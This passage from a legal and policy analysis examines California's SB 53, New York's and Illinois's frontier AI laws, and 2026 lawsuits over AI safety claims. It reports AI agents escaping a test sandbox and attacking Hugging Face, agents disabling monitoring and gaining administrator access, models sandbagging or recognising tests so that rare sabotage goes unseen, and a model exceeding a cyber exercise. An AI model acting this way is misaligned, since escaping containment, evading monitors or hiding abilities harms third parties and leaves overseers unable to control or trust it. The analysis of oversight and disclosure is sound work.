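| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new office can fine companies over filings | Attorney general; the emergency management agency can fine companies over filings |

The ten topics largely match those in Ball's draft. A company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

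The model report must summarise the risk assessments the company carried out under its plan, their results, and how far outside testers took part. A system card containing this information is enough. Suppose Elm had $600 million in revenue last year and trains its models with enough computing power to qualify. If it ran ten tests under its plan and left the worst result out of its report, it would breach this duty regardless of what customers inferred from the omission.

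Elm would not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. It would instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from that use, normally every three months.

### The ban on false and misleading statements

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they have carried out and complied with their safety plans. If Elm's tests showed that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, the claim "our model poses no biological risk" would fall under the first ban. "We completed every test in our plan" would fall under the second if Elm had skipped a test.

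SB 53's bans don't mention consumers or purchases, so the attorney general, unlike the FTC under Section 5, doesn't have to show that a statement would mislead customers or affect what they buy. Records showing that no subscriber had opened the plan therefore wouldn't help Elm much. The bans also aren't limited to advertising, so they could cover what Elm's chief executive tells a legislative committee.

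The Act doesn't define "materially". Elm might argue for the consumer law meaning, but a court would more likely ask whether the falsehood mattered to someone trying to judge the risk, because the legislature passed the Act to give "the government and the public" accurate information.

In another respect SB 53 is more lenient than Section 5, which a company can violate by an honest mistake. SB 53 excuses a statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Elm's chief scientist may sincerely believe that nobody can get around Elm's filters, but if the company never tested them, her claim is probably unreasonable. A claim that most experts would accept is also unprotected if Elm had private results that contradicted it.

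Legislators added the exception late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The exception is reasonable because developers often find out after a release that a model can do more than their tests suggested. If every such error were illegal, a careful lawyer would tell the company to say as little as possible about catastrophic risk. Some lawyers may give that advice anyway, but large developers can't follow it completely because they still have to publish their plans and test results.

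The exception applies only to statements, and there is no similar exception to the separate duty to comply with the plan. If a manager at Elm misreads the plan and skips the biological test, a court might excuse Elm's later claim that it had complied, but Elm would still have broken the law by skipping the test.

That duty also covers a company that means a promise but later changes its mind, a case that general deception law leaves unsettled. Under SB 53, breaking the promise is itself a violation, so the attorney general doesn't have to prove what Elm intended when it wrote the plan. Elm can still change the plan first, and it has 30 days to publish the change. It could drop the test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and leave the old plan on its website for weeks, but that would be risky because the outdated plan could itself be a misleading statement.

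The fines are small even when added together. From 2028, all three states could fine Elm for skipping the test and lying about it. If each court counted the skipped test, the false claim of compliance and the inaccurate model report as separate violations, Elm would owe at most $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois. The total of $17 million is about a seventh of the $120 million Elm gained.

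However, all three laws preserve duties and remedies under other laws. In California, this makes it harder for Elm to argue that SB 53's penalties are the only ones. It also makes it easier for the attorney general to add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, where the fine might depend on the number of users. And it weakens the argument that defeated the cat food buyers in *Barber*, that a company need not tell the public more than a disclosure statute requires.

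### Incidents and whistleblowers

The laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only incident that counts without harm is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, and then only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

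In July 2026, OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI (Fortune, 2026). Many people would call that a serious loss-of-control incident, but SB 53 would have required a report only if the attack injured someone, did catastrophic damage, or involved the models deceiving OpenAI in the way just described. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

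Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. California and Illinois forbid a frontier developer to punish an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These provisions cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate, but not reports to a newspaper. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and normally pass those reports to their directors every quarter.

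These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The California legislature removed contractors from the bill, so it doesn't cover Elm's outside biologists, who would know that nobody had asked them to run the promised test. Employees who sue get more help in California than in Illinois. If a California employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, a court can make the company pay her legal fees. Illinois's Act contains neither rule.

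### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

Of the three states, California relies most on existing agencies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the attorney general brings lawsuits, and the Department of Technology advises each year on whether the definitions need updating. The Act also provides for a temporary consortium, which would plan a public computing cluster but has no role in enforcing safety rules.

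Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's law, but also set up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The final text does not ban releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. When Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

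No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with this office. Developers also pay the office's running costs. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office can demand more information, but no clause lets it reject a filing because a model is dangerous, so the requirement falls short of a licence. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

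The office's power to write rules matters more. New York requires plans to describe the company's practices "in detail", and the office could specify how much detail is enough. That might make a company like xAI, whose brief plan apparently satisfies California, publish a fuller one. The rules must serve the Act's purposes of safety and transparency, so the office could probably require Elm to explain its danger threshold more fully but not to lower it.

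Illinois also requires a filing and charges fees, but its existing emergency management agency does the work. A bigger difference is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require this. The auditor must see unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied with its plan, its publication duties and the ban on false statements. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

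An auditor would probably catch Elm if it skipped its biological test, because she could ask for the results and find none. But Elm chooses and pays the auditor, and may forbid her to take notes or remove documents. The law also requires her to check whether Elm followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good.

### The first year in California

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have safety plans on their websites, but the quality is very uneven. Nobody outside the government can use SB 53 to find out how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the annual official summaries start only in January 2027. Even those summaries will combine the reports and leave out the companies' names.

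OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to make the law stricter. One expert told Fortune that the change might help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder competitors. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the older Unfair Competition Law.

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but that the company said it was being cautious and had added its most comprehensive cybersecurity safeguards.

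The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had promised more safeguards than these (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The plan also required protections against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said a "high" cybersecurity rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without meeting it.

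OpenAI replied that it had complied. It conceded that the wording of its plan was "ambiguous", but said that the extra protections were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the model report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the requirement didn't apply because the model lacked that autonomy.

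The two readings require different evidence. On the Midas Project's reading, the attorney general would need to show that OpenAI rated the model "high" and that the protections were missing. Altman announced the rating himself, and company records could show whether the protections were in place. On OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would also have to show that the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including an internal safety group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the newer model was capable of long-range autonomy.

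Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and thought the rule "doesn't look ambiguous". The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. This is a good point, because an explanation in a model report that makes a safeguard apply less often looks a lot like a change to the plan, and a material change requires a new version and a justification. OpenAI would answer that it only explained what it had always meant.

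SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous plan. Under the FTC's deception policy, a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. A California judge might borrow that approach and hold OpenAI to the meaning an outside reader would take from its words. If the judge also found OpenAI's own reading honest and reasonable, the good-faith exception would protect its public statements that it had complied, but not its failure to apply the safeguards. The fine for that failure would be at most $1 million unless the judge found more than one violation.

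The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can write whatever plan they like and change it when necessary. The dispute gives other developers a reason to write plans that are hard to break. Outsiders can easily check a promise to add safeguards whenever a model gets a "high" rating. But a breach is very hard to prove if the promise also depends on an ability that only the company assesses, with tests it admits are imperfect.

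## What have the 2026 lawsuits over AI safety claims shown?

In 2026 several states sued OpenAI over safety under general consumer protection laws. California's suit is the closest to what a safety plan covers, because it concerns AI agents that escaped from a test and attacked another company. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on his allegations and OpenAI had not answered them in court, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on Guardian and BBC reports.

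### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the open-source AI platform. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. According to the state's figures, reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days.

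OpenAI admitted much of this in a technical report in August, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. Two models were involved, and one that OpenAI used only for internal research was the main driver of the attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents had been trying to complete cybersecurity tests, and that its own training might have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May. The company called the breach as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security.

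Bonta therefore won't have much trouble proving that the attack happened or whose agents carried it out. The dispute is about what OpenAI knew and what it told the public before the attack, and whether the law on business practices covers a test that went wrong.

### Did OpenAI mislead the public?

In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experiments like this one under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. He also alleges that OpenAI spent weeks ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

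The claim about oversight looks like his strongest. If a company says it watches its tests constantly, and hundreds of agents then attack a stranger for two and a half days without the company noticing, few readers would call the statement accurate. The claim of "robust" monitoring is vaguer and so harder to disprove.

The sandbox claim depends on when OpenAI vouched for the sandbox. A sandbox can fail even if its owner had good reason to trust it, but OpenAI had much less reason to trust this one once agents had started getting out. A court would want to know exactly what OpenAI said, and whether it repeated its assurances, or left them on its website, after the warning signs appeared. OpenAI could lose even if it believed in its safeguards, because the "fraudulent" branch of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) doesn't require intent to deceive.

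He also relies on later discoveries. Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure is good evidence that the monitoring was weak, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew this in July.

OpenAI could reply that its monitoring was normal for the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Common practice can't make a false statement true, but it might affect what an informed reader took "monitoring" to mean.

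Bonta may find it harder to show that these statements mattered to customers. His best witnesses would probably be businesses that gave OpenAI's agents access to their computer systems.

### OpenAI's safety plan and SB 53

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, at least one of which was public. According to Headwaters Wire, he says the company failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the same safety plan. If Bonta has described the plan correctly, it gives him a written standard to compare with OpenAI's conduct, as supporters of published plans had hoped.

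Such a failure could violate SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites only the UCL and the state's public nuisance law, and the introduction doesn't mention SB 53. Bonta could still rely on SB 53 through the UCL's "unlawful" branch.

SB 53's reporting rules would be less useful to him. State officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

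Penalties under the UCL could also be far larger. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000, which is less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. If the judge instead counted one violation for each Californian whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. An attorney general who wants a large penalty therefore has good reason to present a safety failure as a deception.

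### The nuisance claim

Bonta's other legal claim is public nuisance, which doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of many people. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint, which they or their predecessors had promoted for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous.

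Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that these people shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves. This argument fits catastrophic risk better than deception law does, since most of the people in danger aren't OpenAI's customers.

It is still an ambitious use of the law. Lead paint was already on the walls of identifiable houses, whereas Bonta is mostly worried about future attacks. OpenAI will probably say that it has fixed the faults that led to the last one. Bonta answers that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. He alleges that since July, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases with sensitive health information. In another incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems.

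### What the state wants and how OpenAI has replied

Besides penalties, Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance and restore money that people and organisations lost, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. He also wants it to give up any profits from the practices. Those profits may be hard to calculate because the internal model that drove the attack wasn't on sale.

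A judge who ordered changes could start with promises OpenAI has already made. In August the company said it was creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, controlling access to model weights more tightly and using more computing power for monitoring, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). The court then wouldn't have to invent its own safety standards, but someone would still have to check that OpenAI obeyed the order.

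OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said that their models staged similar attacks, according to the BBC report that Bot Mutiny summarises. OpenAI's complaint is reasonable as an objection to Bonta's choice of defendant, but it is a weak defence. If OpenAI's statements misled people, its competitors' loss of control over their own agents doesn't excuse that. The attack was also easier to foresee if labs already knew that agents tended to escape.

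OpenAI's conduct since July may help it more. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had published a detailed report, commissioned a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing further cases. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI also said most of the cases it had identified were of low severity, with little or no impact. These points might persuade a judge to reduce a penalty or decide that an order is unnecessary, but they don't settle whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true.

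### How the 80 incidents came to light

Bonta writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that, according to his office, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Where it came from |
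|---|---|---|
| 21 July | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had alerted it |
| 5 August | The agents' secret message board | OpenAI's presentation at a security conference |
| 26 August | The warning signs since May, and how the agents worked together | OpenAI's 37-page report and a 91-page outside review |
| 23 September | Attempts on four more targets, and the breach of an Australian government website | The New York Times and the BBC |
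| October | Agents' ability to disable monitoring inside OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 16 November | More than 80 losses of control | The state's complaint, from what OpenAI had told the attorney general |

OpenAI disclosed much of this itself, but it limited what outsiders could examine. Fortune (2026) reports that it asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they noted. But the behaviour had emerged in May, so the review left out most of the period in which OpenAI might have noticed it and acted.

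Bonta announced his investigation in September. He says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can publish a lot and still withhold what an investigator asks for.

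The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because, as Bot Mutiny points out, the Guardian's report doesn't describe the incidents. Some might be trivial, such as an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid, and others might resemble the Hugging Face attack. If most were minor, the fifty or so that OpenAI hadn't disclosed may be less alarming than they sound, but without the details outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

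OpenAI may not have been required to publish any of them, so Bonta would have a stronger argument that OpenAI told a half-truth than that it stayed silent. Customers who hear that a company has robust monitoring of its agents will probably assume that it doesn't repeatedly lose control of them.

Several of his most damaging facts come from OpenAI's own reports and from what it told his office. A competitor's lawyer might conclude that it is legally safer to investigate escapes less thoroughly, or at least to write less down.

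### ChatGPT and children

On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI that make a more familiar consumer claim, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to Boone, the states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, titled her announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

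Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI in June. Smalley reports that he also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused the defendants of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers. OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. Neither Boone nor Smalley, writing in mid-November, reports a ruling in any of these cases.

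Plaintiffs can much more easily show that ordinary users relied on this kind of claim. Suppose a father reads on Elm's sign-up page that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, pays for a subscription and gives it to his daughter. He saw the claim just before he paid, and it concerned a danger to his own child. He can plausibly say that he would not have paid if he had known the chatbot sometimes encouraged self-harm. A subscriber suing over Elm's sandboxes would have to say that she had read about them and would have cancelled to protect a company she had never dealt with.

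An attorney general doesn't usually need a witness like this parent, but such parents help prove that the claim mattered. The evidence is also easier for a jury to understand. Lawyers can show a company's advertising alongside a record of what its chatbot told a child, without needing access to the company's research systems.

The states still have to prove their case. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable parent takes "safe" to mean that a chatbot will never give a bad answer, and point to its warnings and parental controls. If the states seek compensation for particular injuries, they may also have to show that the chatbot caused those injuries, which is difficult when a user was already ill or in danger.

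These suits could succeed without the public learning much about catastrophic risk, because they concern claims about a finished product and harm to its users. A developer could make its chatbot much safer for teenagers and still run dangerous experiments.

### Using the companies' warnings against them

Also in November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX under the UCL. They ask for court orders, not money. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, by Platkin LLP, begins with what the companies and their leaders have said about AI's dangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Google DeepMind published a paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In a securities filing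 that month, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

In a deception case the enforcer argues that a company's statements were misleading. The nonprofits argue that these warnings are true, and that the companies are breaking the law by continuing anyway without a realistic plan to prevent the harm. This fits the UCL's "unfair" branch better than its "fraudulent" one, and a company can't answer it by showing that it was honest about the risk. (Bonta uses both kinds of statement. He cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to show that it knew the danger, and its assurances to show that it misled people.)

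The quotations vary in strength as evidence. Altman's remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, long before ChatGPT, so a judge may learn little from it about how OpenAI runs its tests today. Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI, and "really, really badly" could mean something short of extinction. Recent incidents are more useful to the nonprofits, which allege, for example, that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

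Even if the court accepts that the risks are real, the nonprofits must still show that taking them is unfair, and California judges disagree on what "unfair" means. The companies will probably stress the benefits of AI and say that less careful developers would take their place if they stopped.

Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must also show that the violation cost them money or property. The state's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify if it spends resources responding to a threat to its existing mission. Money it spends on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

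The remedy may be the biggest obstacle. The nonprofits write that the companies "must be stopped". To draft an order, a judge would have to decide which work should stop and how safe a model must be before that work can resume. California judges sometimes decline UCL cases that would require complex policy decisions like these. Bonta has a stronger position when he asks a court to hold one company to its own assurances.

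### Acting after an incident

The response to the Hugging Face attack came fairly quickly and did not require a new regulator. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack, under a law that predates the company. The FTC has opened an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI companies' technology poses to consumers' digital security, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises. A legal nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, in a case OpenAI calls completely without merit.

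But these bodies depend heavily on what a company chooses to tell them. The outside reviewers could work at OpenAI's offices because the company had asked for the review, and it chose the dates they would study. Bonta can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and models may change a good deal in the meantime.

A chance to intervene can pass quickly, as it did that autumn. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and the pause ended the next day. The UCL did not let him require OpenAI to prove that it was safe to resume. He could have asked a judge for an emergency order, but he was still trying to get the evidence he would have needed.

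In principle he could have acted much earlier, because a misleading assurance is enough for a UCL case. According to OpenAI, the behaviour emerged in May, but the public didn't learn this until August. The public can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned the problem in the confidential summaries on internal use that SB 53 requires. In the end, Hugging Face alerted OpenAI.

Consumer law usually works this way, with early victims' complaints helping to protect later customers. That is tolerable when the first incident does limited damage. At his press conference, Bonta warned that AI agents could hack into the power grid and medical institutions. If the agents had broken into a hospital network in July, he would have had the same legal powers and would probably have learned of the danger no sooner.

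## What can a published safety plan reveal about a model's risks, and what can it not?

A published safety plan describes what a developer intends to do. OpenAI had one on its website in May 2026, when its agents began to misbehave, and in July, when they attacked Hugging Face. Readers could learn from the plan that OpenAI considered this kind of behaviour dangerous, but not that the behaviour had started. A developer's findings appear in model reports, which each cover a particular model, and in risk reports, which Anthropic now publishes every few months to assess the danger from its models as a group.

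### What a reader can learn from a plan

Plans name the dangers that developers look for, and these differ a good deal between companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the plans of twelve companies. In the version reviewed, OpenAI split the danger of an autonomous model into narrower ones, such as copying itself, undermining safeguards and "sandbagging" (hiding its abilities during a test). The Canadian developer Cohere left out autonomy and self-replication, saying that studies of such risks "are limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". A company that wants to give an AI agent access to its servers would learn something useful by comparing the two plans.

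Some developers also explain how a disaster might happen. Meta wrote that it maps "the potential causal pathways" to each catastrophic outcome it lists. In one, an AI system breaks into a large company's network from start to finish, even though the company has patched all its software and uses multi-factor authentication. A security expert could design a test from that description.

Plans also contain thresholds and promised responses, which help outsiders interpret later events. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and hacking. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the model had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Because OpenAI had already published its thresholds, readers could compare the pause with what the company had said it would do.

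Plans are less informative about who makes decisions. Anthropic describes in some detail the role of an executive responsible for risk, held by co-founder Sam McCandlish. Stelling and colleagues found that only three other companies mention a similar role, none in much detail. Most plans don't specify who makes the final decision on a release or who could veto it.

A risk report can include information that no safety plan would, such as changes in risk ratings and admissions of past mistakes. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents, although it thought its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also admitted to mistakes, including training a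 model directly on misaligned behaviour and letting unmonitored agents use sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Even so, someone who reads all these documents may misjudge a model's risks. The developer may not know the risks, or may know them and not disclose them. It may also write too vaguely for anyone to test its claims, or make claims that only insiders can check. Deception law addresses some of these problems much better than others.

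### What the developer doesn't know

For eleven months, Anthropic didn't notice that its contractors' conversations with Claude were running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web puts the number of conversations at 133 million. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had to revise an earlier, more favourable judgment about chemical and biological risk, as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

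The company also had trouble finding out what its models had done. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, but the search missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, staff found a fourth incident that had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first pass through 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found no other incident as serious, though how reassuring this is depends on how well Claude judges its own transcripts.

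Those are failures of record-keeping, which a company can fix with enough effort. The limits of the tests themselves are harder to get round.

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been given poor instructions or the wrong tools, in which case someone else may soon get a better result. A test also becomes less useful once a model gets nearly everything right, because the score can't show whether the model is slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires. This has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research. Anthropic kept its rating for that risk at "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

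A behaviour test measures what a model chooses to do, and one limit is that it can miss rare misbehaviour if there are too few runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Misbehaviour that frequent is easy to catch, but if the model misbehaved only once in 1,000 runs on average, a test of 43 runs would miss it about 96% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence level that a model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, Elm would need about three million runs without a failure.

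Those runs would also have to resemble real use, and a model may be able to detect that they don't. Suppose Elm's model sabotages one real task in 50, and Elm runs 200 tests. If the model behaves the same way in tests, the chance that Elm sees no sabotage is only about 2%. Now suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten and sabotages none of those. It then sabotages only one test in 500, and the chance that Elm sees no sabotage rises to about 67%, although customers face the same danger as before.

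In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its argument has limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies' training may have taught models only to do well on alignment tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, sees no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control.

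Tests can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is, because a model might attack a computer it believes is imaginary but leave a real one alone. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude's behaviour was still dangerous because the computers were real, but it doesn't establish what Claude would have done if it had known that.

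Deception law can do little when a company honestly doesn't know that its model is unsafe. Suppose an AI company, Elm, writes, "We ran 200 tests for sabotage and found none." The statement is true, and most experts consider the tests reasonable, but the model later sabotages one task in 50. Elm has falsely reassured the public without breaking the law. Writing "Our model does not sabotage its users' work" would be riskier, because even an honest mistake can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, though the good-faith exception in SB 53 might protect Elm under that California law. A careful lawyer will therefore tell Elm to report its tests and let readers draw the conclusion.

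The law does apply to a developer that makes claims it has not tried to check. If Elm had run no tests for sabotage, it could face legal action over either sentence.

### What the developer knows and withholds

In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it redacted some passages because they would have made misuse more likely, and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Few people would want a company to publish advice on getting around its biological filters. Redacting commercial secrets is more awkward, because the company itself decides how to weigh its interest against the public's. In the pilot, Anthropic at least showed METR the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were justified.

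In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but commercial secrecy kept a great deal of information from readers. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards or regulators are ready.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points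 out that METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

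Redactions can prevent readers from checking the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. McCandlish defended the redactions on X, also citing commercial secrecy, but conceded that they made METR's conclusions harder to check.

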